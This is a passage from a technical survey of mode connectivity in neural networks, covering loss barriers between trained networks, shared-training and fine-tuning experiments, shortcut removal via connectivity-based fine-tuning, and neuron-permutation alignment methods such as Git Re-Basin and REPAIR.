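For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variance of the loss was 0.0021 along the resulting curve and 0.056 along an ordinary one, or standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.24. On heavily blurred test images, the network at the curve's midpoint was up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate than the one at the midpoint of an ordinary curve. Some networks inside the curve had a lower loss than the average of its two ends. The ordinary curves in this comparison were far from flat, which also bears on the dispute over the 2018 method.

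Narrowness also affects further training, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let x be the position along a path and y the sideways distance from it, and let the loss be ½k(x)y², where k(x) is the curvature of the valley at x. Every point with y = 0 has zero loss, so the path has no barrier in the usual sense. But the noise from training on random batches keeps pushing y away from zero. When y is not zero, the gradient along the path is ½k′(x)y², so each step moves x toward smaller k. If the noise acts like heat at temperature T, the average of y² is T/k, and the average push on x is the same as the push down a hill of height ½T ln k(x). If the valley is 100 times more curved in the middle than at the ends, the hill is about 2.3T high.

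Such an obstacle is called an entropic barrier. The loss along the path is flat, but noisy training still drifts back toward the ends, where the low-loss region is wider. The noise in real training is not exactly like heat, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The drift matters when merging networks, because further training of a network taken from the middle of a curve may carry it back toward one of the two networks it was meant to combine.

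## Straight lines between networks that share their early training

The curved paths found in 2018 join networks that share only a task. When two networks also share the first part of their training, a straight line is often enough. Frankle and colleagues measured how much training the networks have to share and found that it was at most about a fifth of the run, judged by error on test images.

### Splitting one training run in two

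Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in a random order, usually after random changes such as cropping or flipping. The splitting experiment gives two networks the same starting weights and lets the image order and the changes differ only from a chosen moment on.

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order of images and its own random changes.
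4. Measure the error along the straight line between the two finished networks, and subtract the mean error of the two ends from the highest value.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

At k = 0 the copies share only their random starting weights. Copies made at the last step are identical, so the barrier must vanish somewhere in between. The experiment measures how early this happens. For each network, Frankle and colleagues averaged nine results, with three runs from each of three random starts. The table gives the point from which the barrier in test error stayed below their 2% threshold. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

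| Network | Images | Copies can part after | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes over the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes over the data | 20% |

LeNet, which has by far the smallest task, needs no shared training. For the other four networks, if the copies separate at k = 0, the error on the line between them rises to the level of random guessing, so sharing only the random starting weights is not enough. The ImageNet results look a little worse on the training images than on the test images. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappears at a later k, and the barrier for Inception-v3 was still present at the latest k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

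Copies that separate later also have less training time left to drift apart, which might explain the whole effect. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of k, with the learning rate set back to its initial schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the effect depends on the state of the network when the copies separate.

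In the landscape (vw − 1)² from the first section, when two copies separate can determine whether they end in the same valley. Suppose training starts at (0.1, −0.1), exactly halfway between the two valleys. Near the origin, each step with η = 0.05 multiplies the sum v + w by about 1.1 and the difference v − w by about 0.9. The sum starts at zero, so without noise the weights slide toward the origin and stay there. With noise, some early step makes the sum slightly positive or negative, and it then grows. A sum of 0.01 reaches 0.5 in about 40 steps, and by then ordinary noise is too weak to change its sign. Two copies that separate at the start may therefore end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a loss of 1 halfway between them, while two that separate when the sum is 0.5 both end near (1, 1).

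The copies need not be trained on the same examples. Frankle and colleagues mention one earlier case, in which Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained small networks from the same starting weights on separate portions of MNIST and found that test error was constant along the straight line between them. This is slightly closer to training on two tasks, but both portions contained the same kind of digits, and MNIST is also the dataset on which LeNet needed no shared training.

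The barrier between copies also predicted whether a network could be trained to full accuracy with most of its weights removed. Engineers can often delete most of a trained network's weights, the ones closest to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Frankle and colleagues did this, set the remaining weights back to their values at step k, and trained the small network again. A VGG-16 with 1.5% of its weights reached 90.9% accuracy when they went back to step 0, against 93.7% for the full network. When they went back to about step 1,000, it matched the full network, and the barrier between two copies of the small network vanished at about the same step. With this many weights deleted, the small networks in these experiments reached full accuracy only when there was no barrier between their copies.

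### Curvature after the loss barrier has gone

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both the loss and its curvature along the line. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest.

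The loss varies more along the line than the curvature does when the copies split early, but when they split late, the loss is almost flat and the curvature still has a bump in the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100. Their ratio is stricter than a barrier because it counts a rise in loss from 0.001 to 0.002 as a doubling, so their splitting points can't be compared directly with those based on the 2% threshold of Frankle and colleagues.

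A bump in curvature is the entropic barrier described in the previous section. Di Carlo and colleagues measured how it pushes networks along curved paths between unrelated Wide ResNets. They trained a network from a point inside such a path, moving it back onto the path every 15 steps. The network drifted toward the nearer end, even over a stretch where the loss rose slightly, and it drifted faster with small batches and high learning rates. Without being moved back, the networks left the path. Averaging weights avoids this barrier by placing a network directly in the middle of the line, which noisy training would rarely reach.

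Lanzillotta and Hofmann describe flat oceans, convex regions of weight space in which all networks give nearly the same outputs on the dataset. Because the regions are convex, the straight line between any two networks in the same ocean stays inside it and has no loss barrier. Many weight changes leave the outputs nearly the same. For example, if a ReLU unit is off for certain images, changing its incoming weights has no effect as long as the change affects only those images and leaves the unit off. In small networks trained to high accuracy on MNIST, 16 to 64% of the dimensions in the second and third hidden layers could be changed, one layer at a time, with no effect in a simplified model where every unit keeps its original slope. In the real network, such changes are safe only up to a limited distance. Two networks do not need to share an ocean to be linearly connected, since they can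 make different mistakes and still have a flat line between them.

### Copies of one pretrained network

Most networks used in practice are fine-tuned, meaning that engineers take a network already trained on a large general dataset and continue training it on their own, usually smaller, dataset. Fine-tuning two copies of the same network amounts to the splitting experiment with a very large k, except that the training data change after the split.

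Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested such copies. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet twice on each of four collections of 50,000 images: photographs, clip art, quick drawings by players of an online game, and chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same images from random weights. Pairs of fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them, and some networks on the line were slightly better than both ends. Pairs trained from random weights had large barriers, which were only a little smaller when both networks started from the same random weights. This agrees with the k = 0 results above.

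Fine-tuned networks also stay closer together in weight space than networks trained from random weights. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, and two trained from random weights were 822 apart. On photographs, the distances were 193 and 815. The distances differed much less on X-rays (200 and 255), but only the pair trained from random weights had a barrier, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference in barriers.

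Neyshabur and colleagues also extended each line beyond its two ends and found that the fine-tuned networks lie close to the edge of the flat region. This may be why a network between them can perform better than either.

Neyshabur and colleagues also started fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints in the pretraining run. Checkpoints after a certain point led to final accuracy no lower than the last checkpoint did, and that point came much sooner for quick drawings than for photographs or clip art. They think the network enters its final low-loss region partway through pretraining and stays there during fine-tuning. The accuracy results fit that account, but a direct test would be to measure the loss barrier between copies trained from the same checkpoint, for each checkpoint, as Frankle and colleagues did.

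Fine-tuned copies are the easiest networks to combine, partly because they inherit the same neuron order. A unit that handles positive inputs in one copy most likely does so in the other, which avoids the problem of networks A and B in the first section. The copies' signals are also similar. If matched units have a correlation of 0.95, the averaged unit keeps about 98% of the original variance, compared with about 70% for separately trained networks after matching.

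The shape of the loss also helps. If a task's loss rises like a parabola from near zero at the copy trained for it, as in the two-task example of the first section, the midpoint has only a quarter of the loss at the other end. Neyshabur and colleagues have some evidence for this from photographs, clip art and drawings that all use the same 345 classes. They tested networks along the straight line between two networks fine-tuned on different kinds of images, using one kind for the test. Performance was better in the middle, with no barrier.

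### Text classifiers that end up in different places

Neyshabur and colleagues studied only images. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model that was for years a standard starting point for text classifiers. In MNLI, the model judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first; in QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. They compared 100 fine-tuned models each for MNLI and QQP and 48 for CoLA. Within a task, the models differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the new output head.

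Sorting the models into groups required a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any piece of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because of the hump between the second and fourth points. Juneja and colleagues computed this gap for every pair of models, using the loss on ordinary held-out examples, and grouped models with small gaps between them.

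On MNLI and QQP the models fell into two clusters, with small gaps within each cluster and larger ones between them. The clusters also behaved differently on diagnostic sets built to catch shortcuts. The diagnostic set for MNLI contains sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings. "The driver thanked the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse thanked the driver", but a model that only compares words will predict that it does.

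| Task and score (×100) | Large cluster, ordinary examples | Small cluster, ordinary examples | Large cluster, diagnostic | Small cluster, diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks with unequal classes, and higher is better for both. The result is clearest on MNLI, where all twelve models in the small cluster score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the large cluster's average on the diagnostic set. Even the large cluster does badly, since a coin flip would score 50. On QQP, the clusters differ by little more than a point on the diagnostic set, and scores on ordinary examples predict the gaps better than diagnostic scores do. On CoLA, the small cluster contains only one of the 48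 models.

Neither MNLI cluster does better on every test. Juneja and colleagues used a different trap, in which the second sentence is a phrase taken from the first. For example, "The train is late" does not follow from "If the train is late, we walk." The small cluster tends to do better on this trap. Its models seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while those in the large cluster take account of sentence structure and are misled by it.

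Juneja and colleagues also checked whether reordering neurons would remove the barriers. A standard matching method found no better order, though it may have missed one. The sharpness of the loss around each model predicted its behaviour poorly. Ordinary distance between the weights predicted it about as well as the convexity gap did, so the barrier may reflect how far apart the models are. More training did not bring the clusters together. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the large cluster, but models well inside either cluster moved further in.

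Using the curve training of Garipov and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues could still connect models from different MNLI clusters by curved paths on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The loss on the diagnostic set peaked along these paths, so a network in the middle of one can do well on ordinary data but have a worse strategy than the networks at either end.

Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, on MNLI. The barriers were about as large as before, but the models did much better on the word-overlap set. The clusters also mostly disappeared, and the gaps shrank dramatically, when they trained the new output head alone before training the whole network. With the rest of the network fixed, training the head is a convex problem with no separate valleys, so every run starts its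 full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Training the heads first would probably help anyone who wants to average fine-tuned networks later.

These barriers may explain why Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models works well for images and less well for text. An average of two models from different clusters can land on the barrier between them.

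In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues studied how connectivity depends on a language model's pretraining and on the method used to adapt it to a task. They also studied how the model's knowledge changes along a path between two solutions. Separately pretrained language models are harder to connect than copies of one pretrained model. For example, the GPT-2 models of Zhang and colleagues had clear barriers on the straight line even after alignment.

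### Inherited shortcuts

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, claim that the link between barriers and strategies holds generally. Photographs of cows often show grass, so a network can recognise cows by their shape or by the grass. Both methods work on ordinary test photographs, but only recognition by shape works for a cow on a beach.

One definition of when two networks use the same method assumes that each image is generated from independent factors, such as shape and background. An intervention gives one factor a new, random value and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss does not change. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A network that uses only shape is invariant to a change of background, but one that uses the background is not, so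 the two are dissimilar.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with low loss on a dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons. Mechanistically dissimilar networks don't use the same features. The paper proves the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer on simplified data and tests it on larger networks.

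To control the factors in their test images, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images at a position set by the class, so a network could read the class from the box's position. They trained one ResNet-18 on images with boxes and another on images without them. Low-loss curved paths with one trained bend connected the two networks, but the straight line between them had a loss barrier, and reordering neurons did not remove it.

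They then fine-tuned the network that had learned from boxes on images without any, to see whether it would drop the shortcut. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still used the box whenever there was one. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. When every image in the first round of training had carried a box, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, because the original network had learned nothing about the objects themselves and fine-tuning had to build new features.

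This makes merging fine-tuned copies less attractive, even though it is easy. A copy connected to its source by a straight line along which the loss stays low may also have kept the source's shortcuts, and averaging several such copies would not obviously remove them.

### Using a barrier to change a network

Connectivity-based fine-tuning turns the conjecture into a method. If a flat line to the old network is a sign that the shortcut has survived, then training can look for a place that has no such line. Let θ_C be the original network, θ the one in training, D_C a dataset with the shortcut and D_NC a small clean one. The loss has three parts:

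L = L_CE(θ on D_NC) + L_B + (1/K) L_I.

1. L_CE is the usual classification loss on the clean images.
2. L_B is the average of |1 − L_CE(θ_t on D_C)|, where θ_t is a random point on the straight line between θ and θ_C. It pushes the loss on the line up to 1, which creates a barrier. Without a limit the loss there could grow indefinitely.
3. L_I compares, for each of the K classes, the average output of the second-to-last layer on images with the shortcut and on images without it. It adds up the squared differences, so it favours networks for which the shortcut makes no difference.

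With a barrier alone, the network could end up using any different method, including another bad one. The third term selects the method that ignores the box. Lubana and colleagues report that leaving out either L_B or L_I gives worse results.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the last column, the box is correct but the image behind it comes from a different class, so a high score means the network relies on the box.

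| Data and share of images with boxes | Method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Wrong image, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
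| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Connectivity-based | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the new method nearly removes the shortcut and barely lowers accuracy on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the shortcut but scores about the same on clean images, so you can't see the difference from that test alone. The new method works much less well on CIFAR-100 when 90% of images carry boxes. The network is still right 46% of the time when the box is the only clue to the answer.

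All of this concerns artificial boxes, which are easy to add, move and remove. Real shortcuts are harder to isolate, and the method needs images with and without the shortcut. The method also deliberately creates a barrier between the repaired network and the original, which makes the repaired network a poor candidate for averaging with other copies of the original.

### What a barrier does and does not prove

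Under the conjecture, a loss barrier between two networks implies that they use different methods, but networks with no barrier between them can also use different methods. For example, suppose a model computes y = ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ stands for shape and x₂ for background, and the correct answer is x₁. If the two inputs are always equal in the training data, every model with a + b = 1 has zero training loss. This includes the model (1, 0), which uses only shape, the model (0, 1), which uses only background, and the whole line between them. If the two inputs instead vary independently, each with variance 1, the loss becomes (a − 1)² + b², which is 0 for the first model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 for the second.

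Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models. They expect the loss to stay flat along the line between two networks that use different methods if the methods are about equally complex, and to rise to a barrier if one is much simpler, as reading a box is simpler than recognising an animal. That would also explain why fine-tuning often keeps a simple shortcut, since leaving it means crossing a barrier.

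A barrier between two networks does not prove that they use different methods either, unless one has ruled out symmetries. Networks A and B in the first section have a barrier between them although they compute the same function. The conjecture excludes such cases with its condition about symmetries, but checking that condition requires searching for a reordering of the units that removes the barrier, and the search can miss one that exists. This matters less for copies with a shared start, because their units are usually in the same order already.

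The conjecture is also hard to test because similarity depends on which interventions one lists. If two networks react alike to every listed change and still have a barrier between them, a defender can always suppose that they differ in some unlisted factor. The RoBERTa models come close to such a case, with barriers as high as BERT's and no clear split in strategy. They may differ in ways the diagnostic sets do not cover, or the barriers may have another cause.

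## Reordering neurons so that a straight line works

Copies of one network usually keep their neurons in the same order, which helps explain why straight lines between them work so well. Networks trained from different random weights have no common order. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that putting the neurons of one such network in the right order removes the loss barrier between the two. If so, finding that order would make it possible to average two networks that learned the same task separately. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed fast ways to search for it in *Git Re-Basin*.

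### Every reordering changes two layers

Networks A and B from the first section both return their input x, using the same two units in opposite orders. Swapping B's units gives A's weights, so the line between A and the reordered B is a single point. The swap has to move each unit's output weight together with its input weight, because swapping only the input weights would make B compute −x.

The same rule holds in larger networks. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, and each row of Wᵢ belongs to one unit. A permutation matrix Pᵢ, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the rows when it multiplies Wᵢ from the left. The next layer now receives its inputs in a new order, so its columns must move in the same way, which means multiplying Wᵢ₊₁ from the right by Pᵢᵀ. Each matrix therefore changes on both sides, and the merged network has the weights

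Wᵢ* = γ Wᵢᴬ + (1 − γ) Pᵢ Wᵢᴮ Pᵢ₋₁ᵀ,

where γ is the share of network A. The biases move with the rows. The inputs and the final outputs have a fixed order, so the first and last permutations leave everything in place. In residual networks, whose layers add their results to a running sum, all layers that feed the same sum must use the same order.

Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

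### The conjecture and the theorem

The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues covers most of the networks that ordinary training finds, and its formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width. It leaves out another symmetry of ReLU units, which is that a unit's input weights can be multiplied by a positive constant if its output weights are divided by the same constant. This symmetry seems to matter little because training tends to balance a unit's input and output weights, whereas every neuron order is equally likely.

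A theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and d inputs. Two such networks are drawn at random, with input weights between −1/√d and 1/√d and output weights between −1/√h and 1/√h. For any input of length √d, with high probability, the second network's units can be reordered so that averaging the two networks' weights gives nearly the same output as averaging their outputs in the same proportions. The difference is at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. It shrinks as h grows because in a very wide layer nearly every unit of one network has a close counterpart in the other.

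The theorem covers only untrained networks, and its error bound shrinks extremely slowly as the layer widens. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound takes a layer about 2¹⁵⁷² times wider. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), work from 2024 extended the result to trained networks with one very wide hidden layer. The perfect settings of the linear networks in the first section fall into separate pieces. Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering is enough to connect these pieces if each layer has at least two units, though the connecting path may still be curved. Reordering works because the sign of a matrix's determinant separates the pieces, and swapping two units changes that sign.

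Entezari and colleagues could not test the conjecture directly on large networks. Checking every order is practical only up to about 16 units, which can already be arranged in about 2 × 10¹³ orders. They tried simulated annealing, which proposes random orders and keeps those that lower the training error of the averaged network. It reduced the barriers for shallow networks on easy data but failed on deep ones. So they compared two collections of networks, one trained separately and the other made by shuffling the neurons of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers within the two collections changed in almost the same way as width, depth and dataset varied.

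Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this comparison is weak evidence, because separately trained networks might have barriers of the same size even if no reordering could remove them. Finding an order that removes the barrier would be stronger evidence.

### Matching units as an assignment problem

*Git Re-Basin* gives three methods for finding a suitable reordering. Two of them turn the search into a linear assignment problem, where every possible pair of units has a score and the goal is to give each unit one partner so that the total score is as high as possible. Computers solve such problems quickly even for thousands of units.

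Activation matching scores two units by how similarly they respond to the same data. The matrices Zᴬ and Zᴮ hold the activations of one layer in the two networks, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. The method chooses the permutation P that minimises the sum of squared differences between Zᴬ and PZᴮ, which is the same as maximising the sum of the entries that P selects from Zᴬ(Zᴮ)ᵀ. Each layer is matched separately, and the method needs only one pass over the data.

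Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B's neurons that brings its weights closest to A's. This is harder because the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the full problem is NP-hard, so they approximate the solution.

1. Start with every layer of B in its original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and keep the orders of all the others fixed.
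3. Score each pair of units by the product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights, summed over all connections.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder the layer.
5. Go through the layers repeatedly, in random order, until nothing changes.

In the two-unit example, pairing the units by position scores (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2 for each pair, or −4 in total. The swapped pairing scores +4, so the algorithm makes the swap. Reordering a ResNet-50 took 33 seconds on one graphics processor. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best order of units, and its result depends on the sequence in which it visits the layers. Crisostomi found that the accuracy of the interpolated network varied by up to 10% with the random seed.

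Weight matching works much better with repeated passes through the layers. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited it to one pass, averaging two ImageNet ResNet-50s gave a network with only about 7% accuracy, against 51% with repeated passes. An earlier method by Singh and Jaggi (2020), which also makes one pass but uses only incoming weights, gave 1.4%.

The third method learns the order by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network. It gives the lowest barriers but takes far more computation. Weight matching gives barriers surprisingly close to these without using any data.

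### Barriers by width, depth and architecture

Before reordering, the barrier depends mainly on depth. The table gives Entezari and colleagues' measurements of the rise in training error, in percentage points, halfway between two separately trained networks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,024 units | 2 | 32 | 49 | 80 |
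| Two convolutional layers | 2 | 10 | 31 | 49 |
| VGG-16 | 90 | 88 | 90 | 99 |
| ResNet-18 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 99 |

Even on MNIST, the deep networks perform about as badly as random guessing at the midpoint. In shallow networks, the barrier grows with width until the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then shrinks. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, show that the barrier left after reordering also rises and falls in this way as two-layer ReLU networks get wider.

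After weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they removed the barrier between ResNet-20 networks, the first such result for ResNets, but only at many times the standard width. Kiss and colleagues reported that this requires 16 to 32 times the baseline width. At the standard width a barrier remained, and on ImageNet the matching lowered it by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures:

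- Matching does not work on networks early in training.
- It fails for VGG networks on MNIST, although MNIST is the easiest of these datasets.
- It fails for simple MNIST networks trained with plain gradient descent at too low a learning rate, or with the Adam optimiser at too high a rate.
- It fails for ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that has unusually few reorderings to choose from.

The MNIST failures show that the training recipe matters as well as the architecture, since other networks of the same kind merge without any loss.

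Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that both solve a task perfectly but cannot be aligned by reordering their units. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, and the correct answer is "yes" when x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units. One checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Reordering moves units within a layer but cannot move a check from one layer to another, and all four possible orders leave a loss barrier between the networks. Because training did not produce these weights, the example does not refute a conjecture about trained networks, but it does show that any explanation of the conjecture has to involve which solutions training tends to find.

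### Rescaling the signals

Some of the barriers that remain after matching come from variance collapse, the loss of signal strength in an averaged network that the first section described. REPAIR, the method of Jordan and colleagues, restores the signals. For each unit, let X₁ and X₂ be its signals before the activation in the two aligned networks, and X_α the signal in the interpolated one. REPAIR shifts and rescales X_α so that

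mean(X_α) = (1 − α) mean(X₁) + α mean(X₂),

std(X_α) = (1 − α) std(X₁) + α std(X₂).

If both signals have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, multiplying a first-layer unit's signal at the midpoint by √(2/(1 + ρ)) restores that variance. For the typical ρ of 0.4, the factor is about 1.2. For the unaligned networks A and B, the averaged signal is constant, so no factor can restore its variance.

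In deeper layers the formula is only approximate, because the inputs to those layers have changed too. The exact version runs about 5,000 training examples through the merged network, measures each unit's actual mean and standard deviation, and incorporates the corrections into the weights. The final network has the same size and shape as the originals.

The table gives the midpoint accuracy in percent. BatchNorm is the batch-normalisation layer described earlier. LayerNorm rescales the signals of each example separately, during both training and testing.

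| Network and data | After matching | After matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | under 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | under 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, double width, ImageNet | under 1 | 64.2 |

The two original ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 score 95.5%, so REPAIR removes nearly the whole barrier. On ImageNet, it leaves a barrier of 20 points for ResNet-50 and 13 points for the wider version. For VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grows with depth before REPAIR and stays small and nearly constant after it.

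The LayerNorm row explains why the earlier results disagreed. Singh and Jaggi could not get above 77% accuracy midway between two CIFAR-10 ResNets, while Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm, which stops the loss of variance from building up across layers. In the experiments of Jordan and colleagues, this replacement lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 93.6% to 92.4%.

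REPAIR also weakens the support for the original conjecture. A rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two aligned networks, and Jordan and colleagues say that this kind of correction appears necessary for networks of practical width without LayerNorm.

### Why averaged weights can give averaged signals

A short calculation shows what matching achieves inside a layer. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two aligned networks, and H_A and H_B the signals that reach it. Suppose the merged network is correct so far, so that its signal is the average of H_A and H_B. The layer then computes

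½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B).

The first term on the right is the average of the two networks' results. The second is an error, which is zero if the weights agree, if the signals agree, or if the difference in weights multiplied by the difference in signals gives zero. Weight matching makes the first bracket small, and activation matching makes the second small. In the output layer of the unaligned networks A and B, the brackets for the input x = 1 are (2, −2) and (1, −1). Their product is 4, so the error is 1, as large as the correct output.

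The ReLU activation also adds an error when its inputs in a matched pair of neurons have opposite signs. For example, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, so ReLU gives 0, but the average of ReLU(1) and ReLU(−1) is ½.

When both errors are small in every layer, the merged network's signals are proportional to the average of the originals' signals throughout. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduced this property as layerwise linear feature connectivity and studied it in copies that split from one training run and in aligned networks. It is stronger than a flat loss because the loss depends only on the final outputs.

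*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives a newer account, in which the two networks' computations run almost independently inside the merged network. The mixed products W_A H_B and W_B H_A in the formula above would then be close to zero, leaving about ¼(W_A H_A + W_B H_B). This is half the desired average, and rescaling can correct a uniform factor like this.

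### One order for many networks

Sharma and colleagues separate two versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, any two networks can be connected by reordering their neurons, but a network may need a different order for each partner. The strong version requires a single order for each network that connects it to all the others. If we align B and C to A separately, the weak version does not guarantee that the loss stays low along the line between the reordered B and C, so the average of all three may still perform poorly. The evidence up to 2024 supported only the weak version, although the formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, with a mild extra assumption, implies the strong one. Sharma and colleagues give the first evidence for the strong version. When they aligned two networks to an unrelated third, the loss barrier between the two shrank, especially in wider networks.

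They also found that one order of neurons can work throughout training. They took two networks trained from different starting weights, found the order that aligned the finished networks, and applied it to the partly trained networks saved along the way. The barriers between networks saved at the same step were low. The same order also aligned every network in the low-loss region around one finished network with the other finished network, so copies saved late in a run don't need a new search. Orders computed at the start of training did not reduce the barriers at the end. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear only later in training.

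When several networks are merged, applying the orders found for A to B, B to C and C to A in turn should bring A back to itself. With Git Re-Basin it does not, and Crisostomi found that A came back 41 units away from where it started. His method, C²M³, gives each network one permutation into a common "universe" order and composes two of these to get the order for any pair, P^AB = P^A(P^B)ᵀ, so any loop brings a network back exactly to where it started. The algorithm improves the orders of all layers together instead of one layer at a time, so its result doesn't depend on a random sequence of layers. The merged network is the average of all the networks in the universe order.

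Git Re-Basin merges several networks with MergeMany, which repeatedly aligns one network to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned networks usually performs poorly, which makes it a bad target for alignment. The paper instead merges eight networks in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two.

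When Crisostomi merged five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and applied REPAIR, C²M³ reached 69% test accuracy and MergeMany 50%. For five VGG-16 networks, C²M³ reached 62% and MergeMany 57%. Both methods do much better than plain averaging, which reaches 10%, but single networks of these types score above 90%. Small networks on MNIST merge much better, and a merge of 20 still scored over 98%.

### Transformers have more symmetries

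Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, have many symmetries besides neuron order. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute how much every word should draw on every other word. A head does this with a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, but only the product QKᵀ affects the result. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix therefore makes no difference if K is changed to compensate. With single numbers in place of matrices, the pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) both have the product 6, but their average, (4, 2), has the product 8. Averaging two heads that do the same thing can thus produce a head that works badly. The value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, have the same freedom.

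Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that reordering alone often left barriers between transformers. They align three parts of the model:

1. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, gets a single rotation for the whole model. Standard matrix algebra gives the best rotation directly.
2. The units of each feed-forward layer get an order, found by weight matching.
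3. The heads of each attention layer get an order, based on how similar their products are.

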